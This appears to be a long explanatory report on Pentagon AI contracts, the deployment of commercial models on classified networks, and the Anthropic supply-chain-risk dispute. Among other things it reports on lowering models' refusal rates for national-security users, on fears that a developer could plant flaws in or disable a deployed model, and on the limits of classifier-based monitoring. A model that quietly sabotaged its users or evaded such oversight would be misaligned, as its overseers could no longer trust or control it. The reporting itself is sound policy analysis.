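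Clegg's main argument, which concerned China, was that a worldwide standard for freely available models would probably emerge with or without the United States, and that America and other democracies would be better off if that standard were American. Days before the announcement, news had come out that researchers had used an older Llama model to develop applications for China's military. The old rule had therefore restricted mainly the users who chose to obey it, including American contractors.

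Google had made the most specific promise. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google never excluded the armed forces as a customer, and in the same document it said it would keep working with them on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

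On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles that omitted its pledge on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. In Google's post *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They argued that democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

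Google now judges each project by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it had already promised to weigh benefits against risks for technologies that might do harm, and had excluded purposes contrary to international law. In 2025 it dropped the two flat prohibitions, which had applied regardless of how the benefits compared with the risks.

The companies' reasons became broader over these thirteen months. OpenAI and Anthropic cited particular tasks, such as securing software or warning of an attack. Meta and Google cited rivalry between countries, much as the organizers of the bomb program had cited fear of Germany.Reasons tied to particular tasks limit what a company can justify, because other tasks need their own justification, whereas rivalry with China could justify almost any military use.

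### How an other transaction agreement works

The Pentagon signed its frontier AI prototype deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as other transaction agreements. Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the secretary of defense to enter into "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)" for research. Although these agreements are contracts in the everyday sense, they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases, which includes standard clauses on matters such as cost accounting.

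Congress gave DARPA the power to make other transaction agreements for research projects in 1989, and later extended it to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. Officials and the company start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms they need, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This approach suits companies that do not want to hand over intellectual property, wait months for an award or set up a special accounting system for one customer.

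A prototype project must meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" contractor, meaning one that does not typically do business with the government, or a nonprofit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Government and industry share the cost.
- A senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

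The nontraditional category is broad enough that GAO includes Microsoft, which had $1.7 billion in these agreements over four years. The term "prototype" is also broad. It includes new defense applications of commercial technology, so adapting an existing language model to military planning would qualify.

If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order full production from it without holding another competition. A small first agreement can thus give a company a large advantage over rivals that stayed out. The procurement site HigherGov lists OpenAI's prototype award as "full & open", meaning any qualified bidder could compete, so OpenAI appears to be eligible for such an order.

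Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for certain software programs, and in April the president ordered the Pentagon to prefer them. GAO found that the agreements could be faster but also carried a risk of "reduced accountability and transparency". Ten of the 18 weapons programs it examined had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, and officials said that such contracts gave them a better view of the contractor's costs.

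Even the Pentagon has trouble tracking which prototype agreements lead to production contracts. For fiscal year 2023 it listed 48 standard production contracts that had followed from prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts.

Other transaction agreements are less visible to the public. USASpending, the main government website for tracking federal money, omits them because they lie outside the acquisition rules, as Poulson explains. A second database listed them, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires a personal login. Under the U.S. Code, certain information that the Pentagon receives in connection with these agreements is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests for five years.

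As a result, a $3.5 million agreement for OpenAI to train staff at U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare organization, attracted almost no notice until Poulson wrote about it in March 2026. The payment was then the company's largest publicly recorded one from the federal government. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* more generally criticizes the "minimal transparency" about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

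### The four agreements of 2025

OpenAI reached the first agreement in mid-June 2025, and DefenseScoop reported the next day that a Pentagon official expected more such partnerships. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

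CDAO described a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI. Doug Matty, its head, said that bringing commercially available products into military systems would speed up the use of advanced AI in combat tasks, intelligence and administration. CDAO said the awards would also help the companies understand national-security needs, which suggests that the government wanted more than software.

OpenAI and the Pentagon described their agreement differently. OpenAI described a pilot program for "administrative operations" and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, the handling of purchasing data, and cyber defense. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice, quoted in The Express Tribune (2025), described prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions may be accurate,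 since OpenAI's examples came only from the enterprise side.

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gave further details from more than 400 pages of contract documents, including the original agreements and later amendments. The outlet had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The planned applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and warfighting.

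All four agreements contain a section on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test data based on military tasks, its plans for future AI adoption, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". One stated purpose of these briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies". Officials could therefore influence what a company builds next, and perhaps when it releases it, just by telling its engineers what worries the military.

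In return the companies provide access to their best language models and advise on the Pentagon's strategy for using AI. They brief officials, sometimes in classified settings, on how well their newest models perform and what they expect future ones to do. Google also agreed to report on the AI tactics of American adversaries and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

Engineers and policy experts from each company also join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Other sessions cover "risk forecasting", or predicting the dangers that coming models might pose. According to the contract, the companies know what the next models will look like, and the Pentagon wants their help "to avoid strategic surprise". The results are meant to guide repeated refinement of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous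 systems.

These terms go well beyond an ordinary software sale because the two sides help each other decide what the customer should want and what the supplier should make. Scientists had a similar double role in 1940 and 1941, when Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised on the uranium program while their universities held contracts under it.

The documents have large gaps. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its list of purchases, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended the work to classified networks and provided for company engineers alongside military units, has a section headed "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies'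 classified-network agreements, so the absence may mean little.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) adds that the government also blacked out the entire passage on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" in the February 27 document. An earlier version mentioned "minimal refusal rates," wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon both say never entered the final agreement.

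### Critics and replies

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this was apparently the first explicit account of how much the companies and the Pentagon work together. She sees engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also sees a contradiction between Anthropic and OpenAI's public rejection of certain autonomous weapons and the agreements they signed, which mention "autonomous systems".

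The first point is well supported, at least as a description of what the parties planned. The second is weaker because an autonomous system may be a supply vehicle or a program that patches computers, and the readable passages neither connect the phrase with weapons nor rule them out. The later deliverables are blacked out, so an outsider cannot determine whether they involve weapons.

Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, was by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. In comments the institute published, she objected to the awards themselves, arguing that proper testing and risk assessment take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and that it had recently halved the office responsible for operational tests of new equipment. She accepted that some research projects can do without such checks, but the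 Pentagon had said the projects under these agreements would address critical national-security challenges. She considered commercial models more dangerous in this role than models built for the military, because the developer can change their behavior at will. That same summer, an update to the instructions xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, had led the chatbot to praise Adolf Hitler.

When the documents came out, Khlaaf told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it predicts the dangers of its own products. She said the forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that flatter the industry, such as an arms race, and she wanted independent assessors instead. The Pentagon's case for asking the companies is that nobody else knows as much about unreleased models. That is true, but it does not answer her objection, because officials can listen to a supplier's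 forecast and still pay someone else to check it.

OpenAI replied that its tools support "legitimate national security work" and that its signed agreement rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. The Pentagon has defended the awards mainly in general terms. Its spokesperson Sean Parnell said in 2025 that soldiers needed "21st-century technology in order to defeat 21st-century threats".

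According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it can deal well with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress debated control of nuclear research for months in open hearings in 1946, whereas a news outlet had to sue to see the documents that contain the comparable terms for AI.

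### Who pays

A ceiling of $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a frontier developer. The revenue figures below are yearly rates projected from recent sales. OpenAI's comes from The Express Tribune, and Anthropic's come from an investor cited by the Financial Times and quoted by Poulson.

| Developer and date | Yearly revenue rate | $100 million as a share |
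|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, early March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.5% |

In little more than two months, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by a hundred times the most the agreement could bring in a year. The government would have to spend $1.9 billion a year with the company to supply even a tenth of the $19 billion in annualized revenue.

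The ceiling also overstates what the companies have received. Poulson found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to OpenAI under the prototype agreement, and HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999 and its end date as June 2027. But the companies also earn government money outside these agreements, including through cloud providers and contractors that resell their models.

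Private investors pay for most of the AI developers' costs that sales do not cover. In March 2025, OpenAI said it would raise up to $40 billion in one funding round, 200 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Nuclear research had no comparable source of money once it became too expensive for foundations to fund, so from 1942 the government paid for nearly everything and owned the result. With AI, private investors have taken the financial risk, and the Pentagon uses models it does not own.

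This gives a developer a freedom that the wartime laboratories lacked. A physicist who rejected the Army's terms in 1943 had nowhere else to build a reactor. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified work in early 2026, it risked a prototype agreement worth about half a percent of its revenue. Poulson takes the $19 billion figure as a sign that the dispute had not hurt the company financially. That conclusion is probably premature, since the figure dates from the first weeks of March, when the government had only just moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work.

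Private income alone does not explain the difference. DuPont had enough of it to work for a one-dollar fee, but once the company had agreed, it made plutonium for a single customer that also owned the plant. An AI developer sells much the same model to banks, programmers and the Air Force. If the Air Force wants changes that would make the model worse for other customers, the developer has a commercial reason to refuse or to build a separate version.

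The Pentagon's strength comes from having several suppliers with comparable products and from legal powers that no commercial customer has. When Anthropic held out, OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted follow-up agreements for classified networks. The legal powers can threaten a company's private sales as well as its government ones. Depending little on federal money therefore protects a developer against the loss of a contract but not against these powers.

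Governments can also become dependent on AI companies. OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay no license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and half the usual price for usage. A company that relied on these customers for its income could hardly afford such an offer. The low price makes it easy for agencies to build a model into their daily work, and the more they rely on it, the harder it will be to switch when the discount ends or the company objects to what they are doing.

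## How commercial models are put on classified networks

The Pentagon had to switch models in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks. Claude had been the only frontier model there until early that year, and replacing it took more than six months. Switching is difficult partly because several organizations are involved in getting a developer's public product to officers on a secret network.

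### From a public product to a secret network

A developer adapts a model it trained for general use to government work. A cloud provider hosts the adapted model in data centers that meet government security rules, and officials authorize that environment for data up to a given level of sensitivity. A software company then connects the model to programs the military already uses, and staff with security clearances work with it there.

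Developers adapt their models for classified networks largely by changing what the models refuse. Public models are trained to turn down some requests about weapons or classified documents, but an intelligence analyst may make such requests all day. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national-security customers, which it had trained to refuse less often when given classified material. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accuses other, unnamed developers of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for such customers, and promises that the Pentagon will get no "guardrails off" models. The accusation partly fits Claude Gov, although a model that accepts classified documents may keep its other limits.

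The Pentagon sorts hosting environments by Impact Level (IL). The definitions below follow DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Breaking Defense article calls IL7 a "semi-official term".

| Level | Most sensitive data allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | GenAI.mil |
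| IL6 | Secret | Claude on Palantir's platform, from 2024 |
| IL7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive information | Planned under the agreements of May 2026 |

An authorization concerns how well the environment protects data and doesn't show that the model's answers are right. A model on an IL6 network can misread a satellite report just as it can anywhere else.

Anthropic was the first developer to reach the classified networks. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The partnership let American defense and intelligence agencies use Claude inside Palantir's platform, which ran on AWS and already had IL6 authorization, so Anthropic did not need a secure facility of its own. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for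 Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others.

Hosting can delay a developer even after it signs a contract. OpenAI agreed to do classified work in late February 2026, but its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports that the government was starting to use them there in March.

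### What the developer can see and change

In a court filing of April 2026, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company could not see how the model was used, had no technical ability to control it and had no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reports that he did not know.

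The government disputed Anthropic's account of its control over the models. It argued in court that the company could manipulate them to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's account is more plausible for a model already installed, because other companies run the computers and classified networks are cut off from the public internet. The government's argument is stronger for the next version, because Anthropic would train it and testers could miss a deliberately planted flaw.

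The Pentagon also had a simpler fear, that the software might refuse a task. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that he had imagined the software failing in a future operation because "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". This could happen without any interference by Anthropic, because training builds refusals into the weights, and they remain there when the model runs on a network its developer cannot reach.

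OpenAI describes a closer connection to its models. It says it runs and updates its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, smaller programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It also provides the Pentagon with models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

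If that is accurate, OpenAI can see and change much more than Anthropic could. Outsiders cannot check this because the government blacked out the contract's section on system oversight. A good classifier can flag a request to track an American citizen, but it cannot detect what an officer does with an innocent-looking list of names after closing the program.

### GenAI.mil and the May 2026 agreements

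Most Pentagon staff use these models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified system that runs at IL5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They wrote "tens of millions" of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents for multi-step tasks. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 99 million, the average user wrote 15 to 76 prompts, or about 3 to 15 a month. Someone using a chatbot for daily work could write that many in a day. Some users surely wrote far more than the average, so many others did little more than try it.

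In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that these figures measure only quantity and criticized the Pentagon for offering no other evidence of success (Warren, 2026). The release says that the tools cut "many tasks from months to days", but it gives no example. Because GenAI.mil is unclassified, its user numbers don't show how much the military uses AI for intelligence or combat.

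The same release, dated May 1, 2026, announced agreements to put AI on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". It named eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and OpenAI develop models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply computing, and Google does both. Michael said the Pentagon had also wanted "open source" models, which it had not sought before. A developer cannot later cut off a customer's access to such a model.

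The eight companies were probably not all ready. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already under contract and others were still settling details. Oracle joined the list hours after the first announcement. The Pentagon did not disclose payments or start dates, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorization for the classified networks. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model, and Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen it. She also asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and the tests the Pentagon uses to compare models.

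Kahn called the expansion "long overdue", mostly because much Pentagon work consists of filling out rigid forms and preparing talking points, which she thinks models could speed up greatly. She also wants the Pentagon to train users against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. She thinks access to several models should help, because users who see two models disagree learn that either can be wrong.

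### Company engineers with military units

OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. According to the text The Intercept obtained, the engineers may go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". A combatant command is a headquarters that directs operations in one region, such as the Middle East, or of one kind, such as cyberwarfare. Service components are the parts of the Army, Navy and other services assigned to such commands, and theatre components are units in the area of operations.

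The clause permits these postings, but it does not establish how many engineers have gone or where. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard, saying that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". An engineer at a headquarters would probably notice misuse that a classifier misses. But the engineer is there to make the system useful to the officers, and may find it hard to object to how they use it, especially during a war.

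### What is known about use in operations

Claude's main military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining classified data and presenting it to commanders. Named officials have confirmed this. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic said in February that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

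There is less evidence about particular operations. In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic later asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael confirmed to Fortune that Anthropic had asked and that the question had caused alarm. His mention of a failure in "the next fight like this one" suggests that Claude was used in the raid, but he did not say so outright.

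The U.S. military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and has said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Press reports make more specific claims. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, was helping find and rank targets in real time, according to McNamee in Capital Brief. The Intercept notes that The Wall Street Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "target identification".

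These reports agree with one another and with what officials have said about Maven, so Claude very probably helped select targets in Iran. How much it contributed is unknown. The published descriptions fit both a model that summarizes reports for a targeting officer and one that proposes the target list, and they don't establish how much humans checked its output.

### Removing Claude

On February 27, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A California judge later overturned the exclusion, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The handover went ahead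 during the litigation.

The military kept using Claude in a war after officially deciding that it was a security risk, because the Pentagon had no ready substitute. A senior official had told Axios two weeks earlier that cutting off Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Gemini and ChatGPT were then available only on unclassified systems. xAI had just signed an agreement for classified use of Grok, but ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* cites doubts among Axios's sources that Grok could replace Claude like for like.

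A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that exchanging one model for another is "simple". The surrounding work probably took longer. The new model has to run on an authorized host, and teams have to recheck any procedure they built around the old model because two models can answer the same instruction differently.

Progress varied across the armed forces. By March 20, Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith had said that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by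 September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to an internal memo obtained by Breaking Defense and described in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

On September 10, two weeks after Hegseth's original six months ran out, Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said Maven had moved "months ago" and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. ChatGPT and Grok had taken over in Maven. But Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the NSA was using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. OpenAI's agreement, as amended in March, excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, unless they sign a separate one.

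MeriTalk reported that Michael had predicted minimal disruption, and in September he said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. But Michael was a party to the dispute, and the users were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that Maven had stopped using months before. The Pentagon has published no measurements of how well the work went during the transition.

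Michael was more critical of the Pentagon's original reliance on one model. He told Vincent it had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel, since any supplier can fall behind its rivals. In May he had called dependence on a single partner "irresponsible".

The seven months indicate that the Pentagon was moderately dependent on Claude. It could not stop using the model at once, even when its leaders badly wanted to, but it did not have to accept Anthropic's terms because competitors sold something similar. The Pentagon had to adopt a different model when Anthropic left, whereas General Electric took over the same reactors when it replaced DuPont at Hanford.

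### The government's version and the commercial one

Military users can also have less capable AI tools than the public. An unnamed official told Vincent in September 2026 that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a private subscription, as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or reach it through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

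The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents unless that count includes very simple ones or access varies between offices. But the missing connections are a plausible cause. If a model cannot open files or send messages, its user has to copy text back and forth, however good its answers are. Another official was happier with GenAI.mil and had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before submitting it for review.

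The Pentagon receives an adapted copy of a product made for many customers, while the scientists at Los Alamos designed every part of the bomb for one. The Pentagon cannot direct the main design as the Army could, and each improvement has to pass through hosting, authorization and integration before a soldier can use it. People outside the military can therefore have a better version of the model than soldiers do, but nobody outside Los Alamos had a better version of the bomb. Most engineers who improve a commercial model also work outside the classified networks and may never learn what the military did with it, unlike the Los Alamos staff, who lived inside the secret program and knew what they were building.

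## Who decides how the military uses the technology

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began arguing over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model. By March 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defense systems and from contractors' defense work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Two federal courts have since ruled on Anthropic's exclusion and reached opposite results.

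### The demand and Anthropic's two limits

The argument started when Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. Officials told the company to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Officials have also written "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes". All three phrases mean that a supplier cannot restrict any use the law allows.

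Anthropic had already relaxed its terms a good deal. In January 2026 its policy for defense customers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the foreign intelligence analysis it had accepted in 2024. During the talks the company gave up most of the remaining restrictions but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit describes the kind of weapon at issue as a system that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and fires.

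These limits still allowed many uses in warfare. Amodei said in June that if Claude had been used in the airstrike on the Iranian schoolchildren, that would not have broken either limit.

From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The reliability argument could no longer apply once models improve, but the surveillance argument gets stronger because better models can piece together more about a person from scattered records.

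Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on January 9, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dispute then reached the press, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two men met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

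That week the Pentagon made another offer that used some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic thought the text would still let the Pentagon set aside the restrictions when it thought this necessary. On February 26, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

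President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a military supplier could not use Claude even for routine work such as payroll.

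Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael, who had given the reasons for it in a memorandum, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's argument begins with democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that restrain the armed forces, and courts can enforce them, while nobody elected Amodei. Suppliers such as aircraft manufacturers do not choose targets, and if each one added its own moral limits, what the military could do would depend on which company had won the contract. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, applied this reasoning to AI in a statement quoted by Fox News. He said the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if the company's technology is part of sensitive systems, because operational control belongs to the president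 and the Pentagon.

A practical argument supports the constitutional one. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, so somebody has to interpret the phrase, possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also cited the Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, and wrote that the episode gave him "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An officer who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds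 to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that stays in the system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic replied that it was limiting its own product, not the military. The Pentagon could buy another model for the two excluded uses, or for everything, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He presented the limits as based on what a manufacturer knows about how its models fail. Requiring uses to be "lawful" is also a weak safeguard where the law has not caught up with the technology, particularly when the executive branch decides in secret what the law permits. The restrictions had been in force for two years without alarming anyone, and during that time the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility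 clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, since a general may reasonably want a supplier that never asks for a telephone call. It is a much weaker reason to stop a tent maker from using Claude, because that use doesn't affect whether a military operation succeeds. The litigation was about the further penalties. Anthropic did not dispute in court that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that it could.

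### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that Congress had passed to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Small differences in the statutes' wording proved important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense procurement provision drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
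| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
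| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which alone may review such decisions |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Under both laws, the secretary must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets the secretary forbid contractors from doing business with a supplier outside their government work.

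### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

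Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public, and the penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

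The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. She also noted that the government had argued in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract permitted. By that reasoning, the government would have considered the company a risk even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

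The government's technical case had also weakened by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. In court, the government offered no evidence that the company could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of March 4 and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos.

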